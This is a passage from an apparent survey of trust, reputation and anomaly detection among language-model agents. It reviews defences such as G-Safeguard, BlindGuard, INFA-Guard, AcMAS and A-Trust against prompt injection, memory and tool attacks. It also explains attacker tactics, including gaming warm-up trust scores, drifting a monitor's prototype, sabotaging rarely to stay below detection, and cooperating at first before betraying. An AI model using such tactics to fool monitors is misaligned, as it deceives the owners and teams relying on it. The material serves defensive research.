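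Cheats can also do small jobs well and betray the observer on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail counter this by weighting outcomes by value. If fifty good jobs are each worth a hundredth of the large one, together they count as half a good job, and the peer's score is 0.60 instead of 0.98. This makes a good record harder to build, but it won't stop a patient adversary that considers one important betrayal worth the effort.

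**False reports.** Agents may falsely praise their allies or disparage their rivals. Ignoring reports that differ from the majority works only if most reporters are honest. As Teacy and colleagues note, if no agent has dealt with a peer before, only those with a reason to lie will report on it. TRAVOS instead checks each reporter's claims against later outcomes. Kamvar and colleagues consider a subtler scheme, in which some malicious peers upload only genuine files and use the trust they earn to boost others that upload fakes. The observer therefore needs to keep a peer's record as a reporter separate from its record as a worker.

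In a Sybil attack, one owner registers many agents and has them endorse one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this works when a system treats the number of endorsers as evidence and can't detect that they share an owner. To defend against it, the observer can ignore endorsements from strangers. The network can also charge for entry, or tie every agent to a verified owner and disregard endorsements between agents with the same owner.

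*Anduin* (2026) tries to make the attack expensive without requiring deposits or credentials. It rates agents by the payments they have received for their services. Payments are harder to fake than reviews, but an attacker can still pay itself in a loop, so the rating method has to make such loops expensive. Voluntary ratings are so far too few to be much use. According to the paper, agents have left fewer than 4,000 in total on public blockchains.

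A peer with a bad record can return under a new name, a tactic researchers call whitewashing (Such, 2013, *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*). In the beta system, a coder with 3 good and 10 bad jobs scores 0.27 but can return to 0.5 by registering again. EigenTrust removes this incentive by starting newcomers at zero. But honest newcomers then also have to work their way up, and a team that needs a new specialist may have to risk using one with no record. A network can avoid this trade-off only if it can recognise owners who return under new names.

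### What verified identity adds

Reputation is useful only if the observer knows it is dealing with the same peer as before. Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents can't change identity. On an open network, agents can establish identity with digital signatures. The coder's owner keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a statement came from the holder of the secret key.

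Owners can use the same method to sign permissions, a practice known as signed delegation. Suppose the owner of the website signs a statement that the coder may edit the login files until Friday but may not publish them. Before another agent acts on a request from the coder, it can check that:

- the website owner's signature is valid,
- the requester holds the key that the statement assigns to the coder,
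- the request is within the stated limits and arrives before Friday,
- anyone the coder has passed work to has no more permissions than the coder itself.

Developers have begun to build this infrastructure for agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) surveys several examples, including the Agent Name Service, a directory where agents can securely look each other up, and Binding Agent ID, which combines identity checks with limits on what an agent may do. According to the survey, a shared registry alone can't solve the problem of newcomers without a record or prevent reputation manipulation.

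An identity can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. An owner could replace the coder's model with a cheaper one, and the 50 good jobs on its record would have been done by a different program. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) says there is still no systematic way to bind a responsible user to the code an agent runs. Until there is, an observer should be cautious about a good record if the peer's software may have changed.

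Permissions can get lost as work moves between agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, points out that a chain of exchanges can be unsafe even when each exchange is valid. This happens when a summary or handover drops the origin or purpose of a request. A coder that isn't allowed to publish the website could use such a gap to get the tester to publish it, as in the earlier example. If every message kept the coder's name and permissions attached, the tester could see that the request came from an agent with no right to publish.

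Verified identity and signed delegation show who is responsible for a peer and what the peer is allowed to do, but like a signed agent card, they do not show what it intends. A hostile owner can sign a valid statement, and a compromised agent keeps its real name and permissions while it follows an attacker's instructions. If hostile owners can get a valid signature as easily as honest owners, the signature has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Signatures may still lower the base rate of hostile peers, because an owner that others can trace has more to lose.

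Identity also affects safeguards that tolerate only a limited share of hostile members. Yang and colleagues argue that a claim to tolerate a given share is incomplete without rules on who can join and who counts as a participant. For example, a vote that is safe with one hostile agent in ten is no longer safe if that agent's owner can register 20 more agents.

### One agent that won't change its mind

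Trust also determines how much each agent can sway a group's decisions. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people's opinions change in discussion. Let bᵢ(t) be how strongly agent i believes in a particular answer after round t, from 0 to 1. Then

bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢ · sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) · [αᵢ · bᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) · Σ wᵢⱼ · bⱼ(t)],

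where

- sᵢ is the agent's initial belief,
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, or how strongly it holds on to that initial belief,
- αᵢ is how much of its current belief it keeps when it listens to others,
- wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j, with all its weights adding up to 1.

Suppose four agents are discussing whether the login code is safe to release. Three have seen a bug and start with a belief of 0 that it is safe. The fourth insists that it is safe and never moves from 1. If the other three have no stubbornness, keep half of their current belief each round (α = 0.5) and listen equally to everyone else, their belief x follows

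x(t + 1) = 5/6 · x(t) + 1/6.

The three agents who saw the bug raise their probability that the code is safe to 0.17 after one round, 0.31 after two, 0.42 after three and 0.52 after four. They now think the code is more likely safe than not, although nobody has given them any evidence.

The next table shows what happens if the three agents are slightly stubborn (γ = 0.2), give the fourth agent a weight of only 0.05, or do both.

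| The three agents | Belief after 10 rounds | Belief in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not stubborn, equal weights | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Not stubborn, low weight on the fourth agent | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Slightly stubborn, equal weights | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Slightly stubborn, low weight on the fourth agent | 0.08 | 0.09 |

If the other agents are willing to abandon their initial beliefs, giving the fourth agent less weight only delays their adopting its belief. Abedini and colleagues prove more generally that one completely stubborn agent eventually converts every agent connected to it that has no attachment to its own initial belief. But stubbornness also makes it harder for a group to agree, and a stubborn agent that is merely wrong can distort the result in the same way as a hostile one. If the fourth agent were the only one to have seen the bug, the team would need it to refuse to give in.

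To see whether language-model agents behave like this, Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions of multiple-choice questions with six models. They told one agent to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. They then fitted the formula to the agents' reported beliefs, and it explained 85 to 98 per cent of the variation. When fitted only to rounds 0 to 7, it still explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in the last three rounds.

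The attack's success rate was the share of other agents that changed a correct answer to a wrong one, on questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker. In groups of six, the rate was 65 per cent when all messages passed through the attacker, 33 per cent when every agent talked to every other agent, and 24 per cent when the attacker was on the edge of a group with an honest central agent.

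The attacker in these tests was hostile, but a merely self-interested agent could behave the same way. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of a provider that configures its agent to steer a network's decisions in the provider's favor.

### Adjusting trust, and gaming the adjustment

To reduce the attacker's influence, Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner score every agent on questions with known answers. The owner attached each agent's score to its messages and told the others to treat these scores as the main factor in their decisions. The study compared three ways of setting the scores:

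- **Warm-up:** each agent answers ten questions beforehand, and its trust is the square of its accuracy, so eight correct answers give 0.64. The score then stays fixed.
- **Random checks:** every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20 per cent of the real questions.
- **Both:** the warm-up sets the scores, and random checks update them.

The researchers also tested an attacker that knew about the warm-up and answered its questions correctly. The table shows the percentage of agents that the attacker turned from a correct answer to a wrong one.

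| Model | No trust scores | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, gamed | Both, gamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 35 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 5 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 16 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

Against an attacker that was wrong from the start, trust scores helped in every case except random checks with MiniMax. But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly to gain trust, using fixed scores was much worse than using no scores. An attacker that gets all ten questions right starts with a trust score of 1, while an honest agent that gets eight right starts at 0.64. The agents have been told to follow the most trusted peers, so they follow the attacker.

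Random checks repaired much of the damage. Abedini and colleagues present this as evidence that the defence holds against an adaptive attacker, but for three of the five models the attack still did better than it had with no trust scores. The test assumes the worst case, since a real attacker may not know which questions are part of the warm-up. But the defence needs a central owner and a supply of real questions with known answers. For an open-ended job such as writing a login system, the closest equivalent would be inspecting a random sample of finished work.

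### Scoring messages as they arrive

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, need known answers only to train their detector. They collected debates between language-model agents, some of them hostile, and trained a small model to give correct, constructive messages a higher score than misleading ones written in the same context. A protected agent carries its own copy of this detector, so the group doesn't depend on a central monitor. In each round of a debate, the agent

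1. scores every message it receives, given the question and a summary of the debate so far,
2. ranks the senders by score,
3. adds the k lowest to its own blacklist, where they stay for the rest of the debate,
4. writes its reply using only messages from the remaining agents.

Feng and Pan tested SentinelNet on six sets of questions with five cooperative and three hostile agents. They used six kinds of attack, three of which were not in the training data. The detector classified 85.9 to 92.1 per cent of agents correctly, depending on the question set. It wrongly flagged 8 to 13 per cent of cooperative agents and missed 9 to 14 per cent of hostile ones. These results were better than those of the two other defences in the comparison, but fell short of the "close to 100%" detection within two rounds claimed in the abstract. The detector added about 5 per cent to the length of a debate.

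The groups also recovered much of their accuracy, which rose from 70 to 90 per cent by the third round against attacks based on persuasion. Against the three strongest attacks, it reached 83 to 88 per cent, compared with 97 to 98 per cent when nobody attacked.

SentinelNet blacklists agents by how their messages rank, regardless of how bad the messages are. A team with no hostile members would therefore lose at least k cooperative ones in the first round. Someone also has to choose k without knowing how many agents are hostile. If k is too low, hostile agents influence the early rounds, and if it is too high, the team loses good members. A fixed minimum score might avoid these problems, but the detector learned mainly to compare messages, so its scores may not be comparable across questions.

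The detector also learned from examples labelled by whether the answer was correct, so it can't tell a hostile agent from a weak one. That may be acceptable in a short debate, where ignoring either improves the answer. But the detector's judgments would be a poor basis for a lasting reputation, because a weak agent could still be useful on an easier task.

Feng and Pan argue that imitating the style of good messages won't fool the detector, because the detector judges content, and that repeated scoring will catch gradual manipulation. They don't report an experiment with attackers that adapt to the detector. An agent that answered correctly until its target question would already rank near the top, and the detector could catch it only from that last message.

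## Detecting hostile language-model agents from messages and internal states

SentinelNet judges agents by what they write. Other detectors also use either the pattern of who wrote to whom or a language model's internal activations as it reads and writes. This extra evidence can help when a hostile message looks harmless on its own, as an approval from the tester usually does.

### Turning a conversation into a graph

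Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat a team as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents if one sends messages to the other. After every round of discussion, the monitor goes through four steps:

1. **Turn the text into vectors.** A small language model converts each message into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each node's vector represents what the agent has written so far, and each edge's vector represents what one agent has sent to the other.
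2. **Add the context.** A graph neural network recalculates each agent's vector from its own text, the vectors of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent. If it does this twice, the tester's vector also reflects what the planner told the coder.
3. **Score the agents.** The network converts each vector into a probability that the agent is under attack.
4. **Cut the links.** Flagged agents can no longer send messages to the others.

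The network learns from recorded conversations in which the researchers planted the attackers, so they know the correct label for every agent. They used three kinds of attack: changing an agent's instructions (prompt injection), putting false information in its memory, and hiding instructions in what its tools return.

The main measure was the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions under prompt injection, this share started at 29 per cent and after three rounds was 46 per cent without G-Safeguard and 28 per cent with it. In a team of DeepSeek-V3 agents arranged around a central one, the share after three rounds was 74 per cent without G-Safeguard and 29 per cent with it. After training on teams of eight, the detector also cut the share from 51 to 12 per cent in a team of 65.

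G-Safeguard didn't help in every case. When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced tool attacks, the share was higher with G-Safeguard in all four team layouts, for example 29 per cent instead of 21 in a chain. It may have done worse because it cut off agents that were helping the others to resist.

G-Safeguard also can't assess agents until they have sent messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has already compromised some agents by the time the monitor detects it.

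### Learning only from normal conversations

An attacker may use a method that is missing from a detector's training data, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains its detector on conversations that contain no attacks.

1. **Turn the text into vectors.** As in G-Safeguard, a language model converts each agent's response into a vector x.
2. **Add the context.** The detector combines this vector with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team. A small neural network turns the result into a new vector z.
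3. **Invent some anomalies.** During training, the detector picks a few normal agents and shifts their vectors in a random direction: x̃ = x + α · ‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖. Here ε is random noise, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and α sets the size of the shift. If α is 0.5, the vector moves by half its own length.
4. **Learn to separate them.** Training makes the z vectors of normal agents more alike and moves them away from those of the altered agents.
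5. **Score the agents.** In a real conversation, agent i gets the score sᵢ = −(1/N) · Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ), where the sum runs over all N agents. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The agents least like the rest of the team get the highest scores, and the monitor cuts their links.

Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors using AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hostile agent above a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. The table gives the results for false information planted in agents' memories. BlindGuard has two figures because the researchers ran two sets of tests.

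| Team layout | G-Safeguard, attack type in its training data | G-Safeguard, trained only on prompt injection | BlindGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 94.7 | 59.6 | 73.8 and 73.3 |
| Tree | 93.8 | 60.4 | 72.9 and 78.7 |
| Star | 96.4 | 64.0 | 76.4 and 75.6 |
| Random | 95.6 | 60.4 | 75.6 and 78.2 |

G-Safeguard is much better at detecting attacks it was trained on, but performs close to chance on this new one. On these figures, it would do better on average unless more than about half of all attacks were new to it. But an attacker that knew which attacks G-Safeguard was trained on would pick a different one. An observer could run both detectors, but this would produce more false alarms.

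The BlindGuard paper describes its method's AUC as above 80 per cent in most cases, but its main table shows this in only 11 of 24. The method did worst on mathematics problems, where its AUC was between 60 and 76 per cent. A wrong calculation can read much like a right one, so the two may have similar vectors.

The main tests used exactly three attackers, and the monitor flagged the three agents with the highest scores. An observer in a real team doesn't know how many agents are hostile, so this rule has the same weakness as SentinelNet's rule of blacklisting a fixed number of agents.

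BlindGuard also relies on most of the team being honest. Suppose three of five agents are hostile, and the similarity between agents' messages is 1 within each group, counting each agent's similarity to itself, and 0.2 between the hostile and honest groups. A hostile agent then has an average similarity of (3 + 0.4)/5 = 0.68, and an honest one has (2 + 0.6)/5 = 0.52. The honest agents look more anomalous, so the monitor would cut them off first. An honest agent that is the only one to have noticed a bug could be cut off for the same reason.

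### Separating the source from its victims

Suppose the coder insists that expired reset links are harmless. The tester objects at first, then gives in and repeats the claim to the planner. Both agents are now spreading the same false claim, but the coder misled the tester. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent like the tester infected, meaning that it is not under direct attack itself and that it gave a sound answer at the start but a corrupted one later.

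A monitor that looks only for the original attackers will leave the agents they infected in place. Zhou and colleagues let attackers take part in one round and then compared defences. When the defence dealt only with the attackers, infected agents kept spreading the false claims, and the attack's success rate after three rounds was 11 per cent higher for memory attacks and 30 per cent higher for tool attacks than when the defence also dealt with infected agents.

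INFA-Guard uses the same kind of graph as G-Safeguard but also tracks how each agent's messages change. For each agent, it uses the latest message, the difference between that message and the previous one, and the average of all messages so far. These inputs differ between an agent that suddenly changes its position and one that has pushed the same claim from the beginning. The detector then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

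It also uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. During training, it adds a penalty for each agent:

penalty = P(infected) · (1 − A)² · (1 − I)²,

where A is the highest probability of being an attacker among the agent's neighbours, and I is the highest probability of being infected. Suppose the tester has a 0.8 probability of being infected. If no neighbour scores above 0.1 on either measure, the penalty is about 0.52. If the coder has a 0.9 probability of being an attacker, the penalty is below 0.01. The detector thus learns to be sceptical about infections without a plausible source nearby.

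This rule can blame an innocent neighbour. When an agent seems increasingly infected and has no flagged neighbour, INFA-Guard treats this as a missed detection and flags the most suspicious neighbour. If the tester picked up the false claim from a web page, no other agent infected it, but INFA-Guard could still flag an honest coder.

INFA-Guard replaces an agent labeled as an attacker with a copy of one it classifies as safe, but it keeps an agent labeled as infected and has a language model correct that agent's message. The table shows the share of agents in randomly connected teams that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers after three rounds.

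| Model and attack | No defence (%) | G-Safeguard (%) | INFA-Guard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt injection (common-sense questions) | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tools | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompt injection (common-sense questions) | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, tools | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, memory | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

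INFA-Guard as a whole outperforms G-Safeguard in these figures, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how often it confuses source and victim. Part of the gain comes from how INFA-Guard treats flagged agents. Removing its method of replacing and correcting agents reduced performance more than removing any part of the detector.

An agent correctly labeled an "attacker" may not be hostile. In the memory attacks used to test these detectors, the "attacker" is an agent that passes on conclusions drawn from false notes in its memory. In the terms used for the software team, that agent is compromised rather than adversarial. An observer can use the label to find where the false information entered the team and start repairs there, but not to determine whether the agent or its owner meant harm.

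### Looking inside the model

Some planted information is too subtle to stand out in a message. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "do hertz measure pitch", where the expected answer is yes. The planted text says that pitch depends on complex hearing processes and not only on frequency, which is reasonable enough but nudges the agent towards answering no.

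AcMAS, a method presented at ICML 2026, uses activations, the model's internal states, instead of messages. It takes the last-layer activations at the last token the agent writes as a vector h, which summarises what the agent has read and written.

1. **Record normal runs.** The observer collects these vectors from runs without attacks.
2. **Build a prototype.** It scales each vector to length 1 and averages them. The result, μ, represents normal behaviour.
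3. **Measure the distance.** Whenever an agent responds, the observer calculates its cosine distance from the prototype: δ = 1 − (h · μ)/(‖h‖ · ‖μ‖).
4. **Compare it with a threshold.** If δ is above 0.12, the observer flags the agent.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Two normal runs give (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the prototype is (0.7, 0.7). The coder's vector is (4, 3) and the tester's is (5, 1).

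- Coder: (4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.7)/(5 × 0.99) = 0.99, so δ = 0.01.
- Tester: (5 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.7)/(5.10 × 0.99) = 0.83, so δ = 0.17.

The observer flags the tester but not the coder. Both agents' vectors are much longer than the prototype, but this doesn't affect the result because only direction matters. A threshold of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more compromised agents. At 0.08, AcMAS flagged 12 per cent of honest agents, and at 0.16 it missed 15 per cent of compromised ones. The prototype needs only normal runs, but Xu and colleagues set the threshold using examples labelled as normal or compromised, so the full method also needs some known attacks.

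The tests of AcMAS covered stealthy prompt injections, tool attacks and false memories, and compared detectors by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged agents that are hostile) and recall (the share of hostile agents that are flagged). When agents acted in rounds, AcMAS scored 0.94 on average and G-Safeguard 0.72. When agents did not act in rounds, the reported scores were 0.93 for AcMAS and 0.38 for the average of two graph methods, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. The 0.38 isn't comparable with the 0.72, which is for G-Safeguard alone. The next table gives like-for-like averages over the five sets of tests.

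| Method | F1, in rounds | F1, not in rounds | Hostile agents flagged, not in rounds (%) | Honest agents flagged, not in rounds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 93 | 6 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 51 | 48 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 39 | 55 |

AcMAS still distinguishes hostile agents from honest ones much better than G-Safeguard or BlindGuard. Outside rounds, it flags hostile agents about 16 times as often as honest ones, so a flag is strong evidence that an agent is hostile. G-Safeguard flags hostile agents only about 1.1 times as often, so its flags are almost no evidence, and BlindGuard flags honest agents more often than hostile ones.

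Xu and colleagues interpret a large distance as a sign of corrupted reasoning. But the activation vector also summarises everything the agent has read, and a compromised agent has read something that the others have not. AcMAS may therefore be detecting unusual input, whether or not that input has corrupted the agent's reasoning.

Their own test on unfamiliar tasks makes this more plausible. They built a prototype from 100 normal runs on common-sense questions and then used it on agents that work with tools. AcMAS flagged every honest agent. After they added 100 normal runs of the new task, it still flagged all of them, and with 200 it flagged 16 per cent. Xu and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 runs are enough if the observer discards the old prototype and builds a new one. But an observer new to its team may have no normal runs. A prototype built from a coder's work might also make an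 honest planner look suspicious.

In teams that work in rounds, AcMAS updates the prototype after each round, keeping 70 per cent of the old one and taking 30 per cent from agents it has just judged normal. This helps AcMAS follow ordinary changes in the work, but an attacker could try to shift the prototype gradually. Xu and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem.

### When agents don't take turns

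Graph methods do badly when agents don't work in rounds, because they learn from complete snapshots. In each round, every agent responds once, and the monitor updates the graph before the next round begins. But in many real teams, agents act whenever their inputs are ready, so a coder may send three versions of a function while the tester is still checking the first.

A graph drawn at that moment links the coder's third version to the tester's verdict on the first. Although neither agent has done anything wrong, the tester seems to have approved a flaw if the third version contains a new one, or to be reporting a flaw that isn't there if the third version fixed an old one.

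The network also learned in training how information passes between neighbours when everyone's messages are up to date. Late or missing messages make it combine information in ways that did not occur in training. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found this kind of failure in graph neural networks. Training on irregular conversations might help, but agents can act in a great many different orders.

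AcMAS avoids the problem by checking each agent separately whenever it responds. In teams without rounds, it compares every response with the same fixed prototype. But because AcMAS ignores the relations between agents, it could find two compromised agents without noticing that one had misled the other. INFA-Guard tries to work out whether this has happened.

### Judging a message from the reader's side

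An observer that can't see inside a peer can still run the peer's messages through its own language model and examine how that model processes them. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this using attention. When a language model processes a text, components called attention heads give each piece of the text a weight, which determines how much that piece contributes to the next step of the calculation.

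Their method, A-Trust, gives a model the message together with the task and the earlier conversation. For each attention head, it takes the weights α₁ to αₙ that the head gives to the n pieces of the message, and calculates their geometric mean:

attention to the message = (α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ)^(1/n).

For a message of two pieces with weights of 0.04 and 0.01, the result is 0.02. He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Averaging over the layers leaves 32 numbers per message, one for each head.

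Six simple classifiers then use these numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any score is above its threshold, the observer rejects the message. He and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had only one of these faults. Bad messages generally drew more attention than good ones, and different faults activated different attention heads.

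A-Trust caught 77 to 90 per cent of malicious messages across four kinds of attack, and rejected 7 to 10 per cent of messages in runs without attacks. Asking GPT-4o to rate the messages caught only 50 to 68 per cent, although GPT-4o is much larger than the model that supplied A-Trust's attention weights.

A-Trust can check messages with a separate model, so the observer doesn't need access to the models that run the sender or its own agent. In one set of tests, the agents ran on GPT-4o, whose internal states are closed to outsiders, and a copy of Llama processed their messages. A-Trust also evaluates each message individually, so it doesn't depend on an honest majority. When three of four agents were hostile, it still detected at least 75 per cent of malicious messages, though it rejected about 15 per cent of clean ones.

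A-Trust is weakest at judging factual accuracy. Its attention-based classifier caught 91 per cent of false statements but flagged 33 per cent of true ones. For uncertain cases, He and colleagues have another model check the claim with a web search. That works for public facts, but a search can't show whether the website owner asked for reset links to last one hour.

The system keeps a record of each sender so that it can judge agents as well as messages. It removes an agent if more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 questions break a threshold. In the tests, this rule removed every hostile agent and no honest ones, but the hostile agents attacked all the time. If A-Trust catches 85 per cent of bad messages and wrongly flags 8 per cent of good ones, a coder that corrupts one message in five would have only about 23 per cent of its messages flagged, far too few for removal.

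He and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily learn to evade A-Trust because they have no access to its scores. That seems too optimistic, since anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and train similar classifiers to practise against.

### From an anomaly to a verdict

If the observer's detector flags the coder, the coder may be adversarial, uncooperative or compromised, as with the missing expiry check. It may also be doing an unfamiliar kind of work, or disagreeing with the team because it has found a real problem.

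The published tests do little to separate these explanations, because they mostly compare agents under attack with agents working normally. They include no separate groups of selfish agents or of honest agents with unusual roles, so nobody knows how often the detectors would flag either kind. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary agents might not hold for a newly formed team, which may contain few agents like those tested.

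Even if AcMAS is as accurate as it was in tests, a flag needs support from other evidence. If 50 of 1,000 agents were hostile and AcMAS performed as it did outside rounds, it would flag about 47 hostile agents and 55 honest ones, so fewer than half of the flags would be correct. The observer could compare the flag with the task description, check the agent's work, or ask the agent for an explanation.

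Combining detectors can help if they make different mistakes. If AcMAS flags the coder and A-Trust also rejects its message, the evidence against the coder is stronger than with either result alone. But the observer shouldn't simply multiply the two likelihood ratios, because both detectors may be reacting to the same unusual text in the coder's input, in which case the second result adds little evidence.

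### What each method needs to see

The most accurate detector is no use to an observer that can't get the data it requires.

| Method | What the observer must see | Examples needed beforehand | What it flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Safeguard | All agents' messages and who received them | Conversations with labelled attackers | Agents |
| BlindGuard | All agents' responses and who is connected to whom | Normal conversations | Agents |
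| INFA-Guard | All agents' messages, who received them and how they change over time | Conversations with labelled attackers and victims | Attackers and victims |
| AcMAS | Activations of each agent it checks | Normal runs of the same model on similar tasks, and some labelled attacks | Agents |
| A-Trust | The message and its context, plus the attention weights of a model the observer runs | Messages with labelled faults | Messages, and senders over time |

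A company that runs all the agents in a team on its own computers can use any of these methods, provided it can read the models' internal states. Xu and colleagues point out that companies often keep sensitive work on such models for privacy and cost, so the agents that AcMAS can check may be the ones that handle the most sensitive data. AcMAS adds only about 0.2 per cent to an agent's response time. Its observer needs a separate prototype for each type of model, and Xu and colleagues have not yet tested it on teams that mix types.

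The observer in the login example has much less information, because the planner, coder and tester belong to different owners and A2A doesn't give it their activations or the messages they send to one another. The observer can build a complete graph only if all messages pass through it. Otherwise it sees only its own conversations, and its graph would miss an agreement between the coder and the tester to hide a flaw. A-Trust fits best here, because the observer can use it on every message it receives.

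Yang and colleagues note that a defence can support claims only about the interactions it can observe. A monitor with a wider view can follow an attack across several agents and through shared memory, but everyone must trust it with their data, and it becomes an attractive target for attackers. Competing companies may not accept those risks for their agents.

The coder's owner could run AcMAS on its own agent and send the observer the resulting distance. This would help if the owner were honest and worried about outside attackers, but a hostile owner could report a false distance.

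## When a hostile agent behaves like a cooperative one

An observer can detect a hostile agent only if it does something that cooperative agents do less often. If an adversary acts exactly as a cooperative agent would, everything the observer sees is equally probable whether the agent is hostile or not, so every likelihood ratio is 1. An observer that starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that a coding agent is hostile will still think so after a thousand jobs. A better detector would not help, because the observed behaviour is the same in both cases.

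An adversary that always imitated a cooperative agent would do no more harm than a cooperative agent where the observer can see. The risk comes from an adversary that chooses when to stop imitating, or that does harm the observer can't see, such as copying the website's passwords to its owner's computers.

### How long rare sabotage takes to show

Suppose a cooperative coder makes a harmful mistake in 2 per cent of its steps, while a saboteur does harm in 5 per cent and works normally the rest of the time. An observer knows both rates, recognises every harmful step, and initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the coder is a saboteur. If the coder is a saboteur, how many steps does the observer need to see to become 99 per cent sure of it?

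Logarithms make this easier, because they turn the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition.

1. A harmful step has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, which adds ln 2.5 = 0.9163 to the log odds.
2. A harmless step has a ratio of 0.95/0.98 = 0.969, which subtracts 0.0311.
3. The saboteur's average step therefore adds 0.05 × 0.9163 − 0.95 × 0.0311 = 0.0163.
4. Going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1 means multiplying them by 99 × 99 = 9,801, or adding ln 9,801 = 9.19.
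5. Dividing 9.19 by the unrounded figure from step 3 gives about 565 steps, of which 5 per cent, or about 28, are harmful.

The true average is slightly higher, by at most 56 steps, because the last harmful step usually raises the odds above the target rather than exactly to it. Detection is slow because the saboteur's harmless steps cancel most of the suspicion that its harmful steps raise. One harmful step raises suspicion about as much as 29 harmless ones lower it, and the saboteur takes 19 harmless steps for every harmful one.

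| Saboteur's rate of harmful steps | Steps until 99% suspicion | Harmful steps by then | Harmful steps beyond a cooperative coder's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 109 | 11 | 9 |
| 5% | 565 | 28 | 17 |
| 4% | 1,159 | 46 | 23 |
| 3% | 4,149 | 124 | 41 |

A saboteur that sabotages less often does more damage before the observer is sure it is hostile, but takes much longer to do it. In a project of 500 steps, the saboteur whose steps are harmful 3 per cent of the time would add only about 5 harmful steps to the 10 that a cooperative coder would make anyway.

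The calculation rarely leads the observer to suspect a cooperative coder wrongly, provided the observer has the coder's error rate right. A coder that errs in 2 per cent of steps has at most a 1 in 9,801 chance of ever reaching 99 per cent suspicion. But an honest, weaker coder that errs in 4 per cent of steps will reach that level after about 1,350 steps on average. With these two hypotheses, the observer will eventually judge any coder hostile if its error rate stays above about 3.3 per cent.

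The observer can detect saboteurs sooner by considering the kind of mistake as well as the number. If saboteurs delete an access log 100 times as often as cooperative coders do, a single deletion raises the probability that a coder is a saboteur from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. An adversary that knows this will leave the logs alone and choose mistakes that honest coders often make.

### Why a hostile agent starts by cooperating

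Two economics papers from 1982 explain why a player can benefit from imitating another type of player. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts) both study an established firm that faces a series of possible rivals. Fighting a price war costs the firm more than sharing the market, but the rivals can't rule out that the firm is a type that always fights. A firm that would rather share may therefore fight the first few rivals, because giving in once would reveal its type to all the others.

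In a long game, even a very small chance that the firm is the type that always fights can keep rivals out. In Kreps and Wilson's version, a rival that enters the market gains b if the firm shares it and loses 1 − b if the firm fights. When n rivals remain, the next one stays out if it thinks the probability of the fighting type is above bⁿ. With b = 0.5, the first of ten rivals stays out if that probability is above about 0.1 per cent, while the last does so only if it is above 50 per cent. Imitating the fighting type therefore works best at the start and breaks down towards the end.

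A hostile coder has a similar reason to imitate a cooperative one. Suppose the observer gives it a small job and then perhaps a large one. Sabotage is worth 1 to the hostile coder on the small job and 10 on the large one, but sabotaging the small job gets it removed. It will therefore do the small job well if doing so gives it more than a 1 in 10 chance of getting the large one. The observer is willing to hand over the large job if it puts the probability that the coder is hostile at 10 per cent or less.

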